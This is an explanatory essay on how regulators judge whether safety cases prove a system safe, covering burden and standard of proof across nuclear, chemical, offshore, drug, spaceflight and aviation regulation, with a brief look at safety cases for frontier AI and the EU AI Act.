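# Standards of proof for safety: what counts as demonstrating that a high-risk system is safe

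## What is a safety case, and what is a standard of proof?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works and oil platforms prepare safety cases, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without one. A standard of proof is how sure someone assessing such an argument must be before accepting its conclusion as proven. The phrase comes from the courts. In England, a civil claimant need only show that a claim is more likely true than false, while a prosecutor must meet a much higher standard. Engineers seldom use the phrase, but any regulator who accepts or rejects a safety case applies some standard of proof, even if it is unwritten.

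How safe a system must be is a separate question from how sure anyone must be that it is that safe. A rule can set the required level of safety to several decimal places without specifying how sure anyone must be that a system meets it.

### The parts of a safety case

Many later writers borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which has long required safety cases for the equipment it buys. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's online safety manual, defines a safety case as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. The application and environment matter because nobody can show that a lorry, for example, is safe in general, only that it is safe to carry a certain load on certain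 roads. The safety case is distinct from the safety case report, a document that summarises it at one point in time.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a safety case into three elements: a claim about the system, the facts offered as evidence, and an argument that explains why those facts are enough to establish the claim. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about security and other properties.

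Take a steel vessel that holds steam at up to 10 bar, roughly ten times the pressure of the atmosphere. It has a relief valve, which opens by itself and lets steam out when the pressure climbs too high. The owner's safety case might contain five claims:

- The vessel is acceptably safe to hold steam at up to 10 bar in this boiler house.
  - The shell can bear well over 10 bar. *Evidence: design calculations, X-rays of the welds, and a test in which engineers filled the vessel with water and pumped it up to 15 bar.*
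  - The relief valve keeps the pressure within what the shell can bear.
    - The valve lets steam out as fast as the boiler can make it. *Evidence: a flow calculation and the maker's certificate.*
    - The valve sticks shut on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it ought to open. *Evidence: the maker's record of 20,000 openings of valves of this type, with one failure.*

The argument connects the lines. A vessel bursts when the pressure inside exceeds the strength of the shell, so a strong shell and a valve that limits the pressure should together prevent it from bursting. The claim about the valve needs two supporting claims, because the valve could be too small or fail to open.

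Rushby calls arguments of this kind "inductive", a logician's term meaning that the evidence strongly supports the conclusion but leaves room for error. They are therefore not proofs in the mathematical sense. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* roughly ranks the links between evidence and claim from strongest to weakest: formal proof and repeatable measurement, then statistics, then independent review, and finally indirect grounds such as the competence of the staff. By that ranking, the water test is stronger support than the record of openings.

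Engineers often draw these trees as diagrams, usually in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed, each claim is a "goal" that the author splits into smaller goals until evidence can settle them. Extra symbols record the context, the assumptions and the strategy behind each split. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, has fewer kinds of symbol and, according to Rushby, puts more emphasis on the text that justifies each step. Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024), in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, treat the two as similar at a basic level. They say a team can use either notation early in a project to work out what evidence it will have to produce, and later to trace which claims are in doubt when a piece of evidence is questioned.

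A diagram is better at exposing a weak step than a missing one, as ASEMS warns. Steel corrodes, so a pressure test on the day of installation is weak evidence that the vessel's shell will be sound ten years later. A fitter could also close off the pipe that leads to the relief valve. If the tree omits these possibilities, the vessel could burst even though every item of evidence in the tree is sound. A bigger tree does not solve this problem. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the judge Haddon-Cave (2017) warned of "a false comfort in complexity" and recalled GSN drawings that were yards long.

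### Burden, standard, criterion, confidence

People often run these four notions together. The valve pulls them apart once it has numbers.

Suppose that the owner's engineer and a government inspector agree on a limit: the vessel may burst from excess pressure no more than once in 100,000 years of operation. This is the acceptance criterion, the level of risk at or below which the system counts as safe enough. Suppose also that the pressure climbs past 10 bar about once in ten years. The valve may then fail on one occasion in 10,000, because

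1/10 per year × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000 per year.

The maker's record shows one failure in 20,000 openings, which is half the permitted rate, so the engineer concludes that the vessel meets the limit. The inspector accepts the limit, the record and the arithmetic but does not accept the conclusion, because one failure is very little evidence. A valve that failed at exactly the permitted rate would average two failures in 20,000 openings, but about 41 per cent of the time it would have one or none by chance.

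Confidence here means how strongly the evidence and argument justify belief in a claim. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the record, the record justifies about 59 per cent confidence that the valve is within the limit. That is enough for the engineer, who treats a claim as shown once it is more likely true than false, but the inspector requires 95 per cent. They agree on how safe the vessel must be and how strong the evidence is, but they apply different standards of proof. They would still disagree if the record showed 20,000 openings without a failure, which would justify only about 86 per cent confidence.

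The burden of proof determines which side must prove its case, and that side loses if the matter stays in doubt. If the standard is 95 per cent, neither side can prove its case about this valve, because the owner can reach only 59 per cent for "within the limit" and the inspector only 41 per cent for the opposite. On the same evidence, the boiler stays off if the owner carries the burden and runs if the inspector does.

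Safety case regimes put the burden of proof on the operator. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official in the Australian government, writes that the main requirement of all such regimes is for operators to demonstrate that they have found and assessed the relevant risks and reduced them as low as reasonably practicable, which is the British legal test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says explicitly that the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

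The standard of proof is much harder to find in writing. The Ministry of Defence wants a "compelling" case, but Rushby observes that safety standards which use such words give little guidance on how to assess whether a case deserves them. His own proposal comes closer to a standard of proof than most. For each claim that rests directly on evidence, reviewers judge whether the evidence crosses the threshold for treating the claim as a "settled fact". The threshold rises with the risk that the part of the system poses, but where to set it is a separate question. A conference paper on the ministry's safety standard, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, describes whether the evidence suffices for the level required as "one of the most subtle questions" in building a safety argument.

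The valve is also an unusually easy case because it comes with a count of trials, which most claims in a safety case lack. The inspector could equally have asked whether the maker tested its valves in clean steam when this boiler runs on dirty water, and no formula converts the answer to that question into a percentage.

### Rules that prescribe and rules that set a goal

A legislature that wants safe boilers can tell owners what to do or what to achieve. A prescriptive rule tells them what to do. According to Rushby's history of the subject, the American Steamboat Act of 1852 required every boiler to have a water-pressure test and a safety valve. An inspector enforcing such a rule checks for the valve and the test certificate, and an owner who has both has complied.

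A goal-setting rule specifies a result and lets the owner decide how to achieve it. Wilkinson contrasts two British examples. The Factories Act 1961 required owners to ensure that dangerous parts of machinery were "securely fenced", but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what the fence should look like. The Power Press Regulations 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it.

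Prescriptive regulation has a respectable record. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules and active inspectors with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. Under British boiler laws comparable to the American one, explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though working pressures more than doubled over part of that time. These figures come from an 1899 assessment, cited by Rushby, that attributed the improvement to better design, operation and technology, so the laws can account for only part of it.

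A list of requirements reflects past accidents and familiar machines. A new design may fail in a way that no item on the list covers, so an owner can comply fully and still run a dangerous plant. The two kinds of rule also differ in who argues that the system is safe. Under a prescriptive rule, the owner proves compliance, and the people who wrote the rule decided long before that compliance was enough for safety, often without recording their reasons. Rushby makes this point about DO-178C, the guidelines for software on airliners, which describe 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software good enough. Many regimes lie somewhere between the two kinds, including DO-178C, which fixes the required activities and evidence but leaves much of the method to the developer.

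Goal-setting alone does not require anyone to demonstrate safety, though. An owner could obey the fencing rule without having to prove it until an inspector called or a worker lost a hand. A safety case regime also requires the operator to demonstrate safety before operation begins. It brings back some prescription too. In the British offshore regime that Wilkinson describes, the operator's own account of its safety measures becomes binding once the regulator accepts it, and running the installation any other way is an offence.

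### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, burned for hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to a nuclear inspectorate and to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act. That law, the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, already required operators to obtain a site licence.

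According to Rushby, the UK nuclear industry used safety cases for design from the 1950s. Histories tend to start in 1965, the year *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives for their formal introduction in the industry, but the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965) consolidated earlier Acts. The current duty is in the conditions attached to each site licence, not in the Act itself. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cites condition 23, which obliges the licensee to produce "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. Like "compelling", "adequate" does not specify a standard of proof, so whoever assesses the case must decide how much is enough.

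Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and engineers could find no good way to fit software into a narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. Diagrams of these arguments came into use in the 1990s, after reviewers had grown tired of searching for the arguments in long prose.

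Safety cases developed differently in other industries. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals. Wilkinson notes that this review was planned rather than prompted by a disaster. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The Seveso accident led to a European directive that drew heavily on British ideas about Flixborough. From 1984 British manufacturers who handled large quantities of dangerous substances had to write a safety report on what could go wrong and how they would prevent it.

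Britain's offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described how his inquiry led to a change in what operators had to do. They had worked under one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspectors, and now they had to identify the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could operate safely. According to Baily (1996), in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Cullen wanted each operator to submit a safety case and have it accepted before operations began, supported by goal-setting regulations. The government agreed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator,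 dates the resulting regulations to November 1992, with effect from 31 May 1993. Operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995.

The Ministry of Defence later made the same change to its own standard. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that the January 2005 revision dropped mandated processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments.

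### Four terms from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published judgement, with reasons, of the risk its models pose.

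Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case concerns one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. They also sketch what a safety case for a frontier model might contain. In their illustrative acceptance criterion, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or higher chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer bears the burden of proof and must explain how confident it is in each claim, but the sketch doesn't specify how much confidence a reviewer should require.

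## How sure must a regulator be that a system is safe?

Regulators usually describe how sure they must be in words rather than as a percentage. British law requires chemical companies to "demonstrate" that their safety measures are adequate, American nuclear officials look for "reasonable assurance", and American drug makers need "substantial evidence". Officials and courts have had to decide how much proof each term requires.

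### Chemical sites and the meaning of "demonstrate"

Britain's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. HSE's *COMAH Safety reports* explains that operators of the larger sites must submit a safety report demonstrating that they are taking "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm if one happens. HSE assesses the reports jointly with the environment agencies.

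"Demonstrate" could mean anything from giving some reason for belief to proving a theorem. In *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, written shortly before the first COMAH regulations took effect in 1999, the HSE official Britton took it to mean "show" or "make the case/argument" rather than "prove beyond doubt". The Singapore Ministry of Manpower interprets it in almost the same way in its *Safety Case Assessment Guide*. Its assessors take the operator's information "at face value unless there is clear evidence to the contrary", and the ministry expressly rules out "exhaustive examination to prove beyond reasonable doubt".

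British assessors rely on prima facie evidence, which HSE defines as evidence that supports a demonstration "in the absence of contradictory evidence". For electrical equipment, this means samples of paperwork that a well-run site produces anyway, such as a study of fault currents in a typical switchboard or the record authorising someone to operate a high-voltage system. HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment* tells assessors to mark a criterion as "met" when the descriptions include all relevant items and the operator has provided the necessary supporting information. Read literally, this tests whether the report is complete, so a report could meet the criterion by describing an excellent inspection programme for a tank even if nobody had inspected the tank in years.

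These instructions give an assessor much more guidance on how thoroughly to examine the evidence than on how sure to be. Ruling out proof beyond reasonable doubt excludes only the strictest standard, so an assessor who has read everything and thinks a claim 60 per cent likely to be true still doesn't know whether to accept it. In the boiler example, the maker's record of one failure in 20,000 valve openings would probably count as prima facie evidence that the valve is reliable. The inspector who insisted on 95 per cent confidence would be asking for more than either country's guidance requires.

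The assessment can be this light because scrutiny continues after it. Britton describes it as a snapshot based on documents. Assessors choose parts of the report to examine in full, normally without visiting the site. They then use the report to plan the next five years of inspections, which check whether its contents are true. They also ask for more evidence where the hazard is greater. HSE's mechanical assessors may want evidence of a full risk-based inspection regime from a refinery, but are unlikely to want it from a simple chemical warehouse. Britton's first guiding principle is that no conclusion about a report implies that the authority considers the site "safe".

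If the operator fails to make its case, the consequences depend on whether the site is already running. Under the scheme Britton describes, the operator of a new site may not start construction, and later may not start operation, until it has received the regulator's conclusions. The operator of an existing site can keep running it even if the report has not been accepted. The assessors would normally issue an improvement notice ordering the operator to fix the problem. Before they can shut the site down with a prohibition notice, they must identify a serious deficiency in the safety measures and obtain first-hand evidence of it. So although the operator must show that its measures are adequate, the regulator must show that a running plant should stop.

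HSE sent a number of safety reports back for more work. Britton (2003) wrote in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* that this meant only that the operators had not made a case that their sites were safe, not that the sites were unsafe.

Ireland applies the same European directive with less room for negotiation. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) gives an operator one chance to supply missing information, within a month unless the authority allows longer. If the report still has a serious deficiency, the authority rejects it and the operator must submit a new one. An operator cannot begin construction or operation until the authority has issued a positive conclusion and given permission.

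### What acceptance of an offshore safety case means

The regulator has more power over offshore platforms. Under the regime that followed Piper Alpha, nobody may operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

In its guidance on the offshore regulations, HSE explains that acceptance means it considers the operator's approach capable of achieving the necessary degree of safety if implemented as described. HSE does not certify that the operator will implement it that way, and it takes on none of the operator's responsibility for controlling the risk.

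The Piper Alpha platform had fire pumps that could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers working near the intakes. On the night of the explosion, nobody could reach the controls to start them. A document that described the automatic pumps would have overstated the protection available that night, even though it described the equipment accurately. An assessor on shore can judge whether automatic pumps would be adequate, but only someone on the platform can check whether they are set to start automatically. Acceptance of the document helps that person because, as Wilkinson explained, it turns the operator's description into an enforceable obligation.

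### How much safety is reasonably practicable?

In both industries, the operator tries to show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* describes this as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The courts have given safety much more weight in that comparison.

The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), arose from the death of a miner when an unpropped part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop every roadway in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The Board had made no such comparison for that roadway, and it lost. Britton (2003) reduces the test to two questions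 for operators: "What more can I do? Why am I not doing it?"

Suppose that the boiler owner could fit a second relief valve. On the evidence so far, the best estimate is that the vessel will burst from excess pressure about once in 100,000 years. (The maker's record alone suggests half that rate, but one failure is so little evidence that the average over all the plausible rates is about twice as high.) Suppose also that a burst would kill four people, that the boiler has 25 years left to run, and that the owner values preventing a death at £2 million. If the second valve removed practically all of the risk, the benefit would be

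4 deaths × £2,000,000 × 1/100,000 per year × 25 years = £2,000.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner would refuse to pay more for the valve than its £2,000 benefit. Under ALARP, the owner must pay more unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has never fixed a ratio for all cases, but in its evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested factors of up to three for risks to workers and up to ten for high risks to the public. An owner would have a weak argument for refusing to fit the valve if it cost £5,000, but could easily defend refusing if it cost £40,000, which is 20 times the benefit.

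The vessel already meets the limit that the engineer and the inspector agreed, but the owner still has to consider the second valve. The owner can't use this calculation to avoid recognised good practice. If the code requires two valves, HSE expects two, since the people who wrote the code have already considered the cost. The calculation also needs an honest estimate of how many people could die, and Britton found operators reluctant to provide one because it would go on the public register.

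ALARP defines when a risk is low enough, but not who must prove it. In criminal trials, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 says "it shall be for the accused to prove" that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecutor must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused exposed people to a risk. The accused must then prove its case on the balance of probabilities, so if the evidence about the second valve is evenly balanced, the boiler owner is convicted.

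This is unusual, because criminal courts normally resolve doubt in favour of the accused. In *R v Davies* (2002), an employer argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because an employer is in a good position to know what else it could have done and what that would have cost.

### Is reasonable assurance 95 per cent confidence?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance of safety before it grants a licence. In a typical example, the NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* for the Clinton plant in Illinois records reasonable assurance that the activities it authorises "can be conducted without endangering the health and safety of the public". In a 1976 case about a geological fault under a plant in Virginia, a federal appeals court decided that this finding does not require proof beyond reasonable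 doubt. The court did not decide how far below that standard reasonable assurance lies.

The question came up again at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the country's oldest nuclear power plant. Its operator, AmerGen, wanted to run it for another 20 years. Six citizens' groups objected because of the drywell, a steel shell around the reactor meant to contain radioactive material after an accident. Water had collected around the base of the shell in the 1980s and corroded it from the outside. A previous operator had removed the wet sand from around the base and coated the steel in the early 1990s, and AmerGen promised to measure the thickness by ultrasound every four years. The groups argued that this was not often enough to detect new corrosion before the shell became too thin.

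In the thinnest area the steel averaged about 0.800 inches (20.3 mm), and it needed 0.736 inches (18.7 mm) to resist buckling. The margin was small and the measurements had some error, so it mattered how sure AmerGen had to be. If the average had a standard error of 0.05 inches, the margin of 0.064 inches would be about 1.3 standard errors, which corresponds to roughly 90 per cent confidence that the steel was thick enough. AmerGen would then win if it only had to show that the steel was more likely than not thick enough, but lose if it needed 95 per cent confidence.

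The groups argued for 95 per cent. In the NRC's *Initial Decision* (2007), a panel of three administrative judges rejected their challenge after the agency's first such hearing on a licence renewal. The panel required AmerGen to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, the American term for "more likely than not". In *Citizens' Petition for Review of LBP-07-17* (2008), the groups' lawyers, Webster and LeMense, appealed to the commissioners who run the agency. *NRC Decision Clears Way for Oyster Creek Nuclear Plant Renewal* (Leach, 2009) reports that the commissioners rejected the groups' arguments by three votes to one.

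The NRC refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95 per cent confidence or any other percentage. It held that the finding depends on sound technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with its regulations.

There is a good argument for that answer. A confidence level makes sense for a set of thickness measurements, but the NRC also has to judge whether AmerGen will keep its promises and whether its engineers have thought of every way the shell could corrode. Nobody can calculate 95 per cent confidence in either. But an outsider can't tell where the threshold is. Two groups of commissioners could agree on every fact, use the same words and reach opposite decisions, and a critic couldn't identify an error in either decision. The NRC could have avoided some of this problem by requiring 95 per cent confidence for the measurements and leaving the rest to judgement.

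### Medicines: one trial or two?

American drug law sets a more precise standard, though mostly for whether a drug works. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection. Starting in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly ruling that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a company needs the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

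The 1962 law also requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. It defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug works. Because Congress wrote the plural "investigations", the FDA generally asked for at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial and confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body.

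The FDA went further in February 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. They argued that advances in science had made a second trial less necessary. The FDA had already been approving many drugs on one trial, especially for cancers and rare diseases.

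Requiring a second positive trial makes a useless drug much less likely to pass. By convention, a trial counts as positive if a useless drug would produce a result at least as extreme, in either direction, no more than 5 per cent of the time. Only half of those chance results would favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose that one in ten of the drugs that reach this stage works, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 drugs, 90 working ones and about 22 useless ones would pass a single trial, so a positive result would justify 80 per cent confidence that a drug works. Two positive trials would justify over 99 per cent confidence.

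The confirmatory evidence has to make up most of that difference. A second trial adds less evidence than calculated if it repeats a flaw in the first, such as a misleading measure of whether patients improved. A single better trial could then be stronger evidence than the two flawed ones.

None of this specifies how sure the FDA must be that a drug is safe. The law requires adequate tests of safety, but there is no equivalent of the two-trial rule. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily show that a drug lowers blood pressure but miss a side effect that kills one patient in 10,000. The FDA therefore weighs the known harms against the benefits and keeps monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

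### When the burden of proof shifts

A regulator can reach a very different decision under the same written standards if it changes who has to prove what. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape.

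The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak of gas past the seals, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

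The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that evening they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe to launch. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his recommendation, also said that his engineers had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and could not.

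Nobody had ever launched a shuttle below 53°F. That gap in the data was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to prove that the launch was safe, but it became a reason to go ahead once its engineers had to prove the launch unsafe. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, defended his questions by saying that Thiokol was using inconclusive data to propose a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He was right that the data were inconclusive, but that favoured a launch only because Thiokol had to prove the danger.

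The burden shifted again in January 2003, when a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. A team of engineers requested images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers refused because the engineers had not established that the images were necessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers, in effect, had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. The wing had a hole in it, and *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded that operations of this kind must be proved safe and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

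In both cases, managers had started, over successive meetings, to treat flying as the default and to expect anyone who objected to prove their case, without any formal change of policy. The same could happen at any organisation that has a schedule to keep and has taken risks before without serious consequences.

### Why the tests differ

Some of the variation makes sense once we compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a system is safe, L the loss from allowing an unsafe system, and B the loss from refusing a safe one. Allowing the system is the better bet when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which works out as

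p > L / (L + B).

A civil court treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If allowing an unsafe system is 19 times worse than refusing a safe one, the threshold is 95 per cent. Wrongly postponing the *Challenger* launch would have meant a delay until the weather warmed up, while wrongly going ahead would mean the loss of seven lives and a spacecraft. If that loss was 1,000 times worse than the delay, NASA should have been 99.9 per cent sure that the launch was safe. Patients can be harmed both by the approval of an unsafe medicine and by the refusal of a safe one, so a faster route to approval is a serious option for the FDA, even though it means accepting more doubt.

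The formula assumes that the regulator decides once. A chemical inspector can return next year and order changes, so an initial mistake does less harm and HSE can tolerate more doubt about a report. NASA could do nothing about a leaking joint after ignition. Closing an existing plant also means losing jobs and investment that a new plant doesn't yet have. This may be why regulators are more willing to delay a new plant, even though an old one is no less dangerous to its neighbours.

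The tests also depend on what evidence people can get. The FDA can insist on controlled trials because a drug company can give its product to hundreds of patients and a placebo to hundreds more. AmerGen had only one Oyster Creek plant, so most of its argument had to rest on measurements, calculations and judgement. Parliament had a different reason for putting the burden of proof on the employer in section 40, which is that the employer knows more than the prosecutor about what it could have done.

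The table compares the tests, including the one that the Thiokol engineers in effect faced.

| Setting | Who must show what | To whom | How surely | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chemical site in Britain | The operator: it has taken all measures necessary | HSE and the environment agency | Prima facie evidence; "make the case" (Britton) | A new site waits for the regulator's conclusions; an existing one keeps running unless the regulator finds a serious deficiency |
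| Large chemical site in Ireland | The operator: the same | Health and Safety Authority | Inspectors' judgement against published criteria | One chance to add information, then rejection; a new site cannot start |
| Offshore installation in Britain | The operator: its approach can control the risks if implemented as described | The offshore regulator | Enough to satisfy the regulator; no percentage | The installation cannot operate |
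| British prosecution under a "reasonably practicable" duty | The prosecutor: the accused exposed people to a risk | A criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal |
| The same prosecution | The accused: it could not reasonably have done more | The same court | More likely than not | Conviction |
| US nuclear licence | The applicant: there is reasonable assurance of safety | NRC | Technical judgement and compliance with the rules; more likely than not in a contested hearing | No licence, or a licence with extra conditions |
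| US medicine | The maker: the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | FDA | For whether it works, substantial evidence, by default one controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence since 2026; for safety, adequate tests | No approval |
| *Challenger*, the evening before launch | The engineers: the launch is unsafe | Managers at NASA and Thiokol | "Beyond a shadow of a doubt", according to Boisjoly | Launch |

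## Can evidence spread across many documents demonstrate safety?

Evidence about a complex system almost never fits in one document. For an airliner or a chemical works, different teams write design calculations, test reports, maintenance records and manuals over many years. An operator may have good evidence for every claim and still fail to demonstrate safety because the people judging the claims can't connect the evidence. Regulators accept evidence spread across many documents, but they differ in what they require to connect it. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, is the best-documented case of what can go wrong.

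### What the rules allow

British defence practice separates the argument from the supporting documents most clearly. The safety case may fill hundreds of documents, while the safety case report, issued at a milestone such as the start of trials, summarises the argument and directs the reader to the evidence. A project also keeps a hazard log, a running record of every known hazard and what the team has done about it. The evidence can therefore be spread across many documents, provided that the argument is in one place. The danger is that a busy official approves the summary without following any of its references.

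HSE similarly lets operators of chemical sites combine sample paperwork for electrical and control equipment with a summary description and links to published standards and the company's own management systems. The rest of the paperwork stays in the site's files, and an inspector can ask for it later.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter about linking safety requirements to evidence. Under Annex II, a manufacturer must present its technical documentation in a "clear, organised, readily searchable and unambiguous" manner. For each safety requirement that applies to the device, it must explain how it shows compliance, identify the exact controlled documents that contain the evidence, and say where to find them. A controlled document is one whose versions the company tracks. The manufacturer must also make someone responsible for keeping the documentation up to date. These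 rules allow the evidence for a pacemaker to be spread across 400 documents, but a file of any size can break them if its only reference is "see test report".

Article 11 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date, and the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the design choices, the provider's risk management, changes over the system's life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

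Article 11(2) applies to AI in products, such as lifts, that certain other EU safety laws already cover. The manufacturer must draw up "a single set of technical documentation" that satisfies both laws. This prevents a company from keeping separate files for two regulators, but a set can contain any number of documents, so evidence can still be scattered within the set. Neither Article 11 nor Annex IV has an equivalent of the medical rule on cross-references. General-purpose AI models come under other articles and a Code of Practice.

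None of these regimes requires a single document. Without one, a reader needs a way to trace each claim to a specific version of a specific piece of evidence, and the medical rule comes closest to specifying this.

### Where Boeing described MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

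On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed outside Addis Ababa. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died on the two aircraft.

Two investigations reconstructed the 737 MAX's certification paperwork. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities spent two weeks examining the documents that Boeing held. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also draws on internal emails and interviews. Its tone is more accusing, but the two accounts agree on most of what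 matters here.

Boeing and the FAA divided the certification of the 737 MAX into 91 plans, and MCAS fell mainly under two of them. One covered the controls that move the stabiliser, and the other covered the flight control computer that ran the MCAS software. Each had its own safety analysis. Because the MAX was a modified version of an earlier 737, many of the documents were revisions of old ones, with MCAS added in places. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS, including its architecture, interfaces and logic, split among several documents. Nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a single, complete function.

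Boeing did not share the more revealing material with the FAA. It sent the agency a summary of its hazard assessment but recorded the details, including important assumptions, on internal "coordination sheets". It also did not submit an analysis of how failures in one system could affect others, although the European regulator had recommended doing so. That analysis would not have helped much, because Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS.

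Boeing also had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising it as a new function might have "greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusted the stabiliser. This was technically accurate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. The FAA and Boeing later wrote 88 "issue papers", which record how they will handle difficult or novel features of an aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS.

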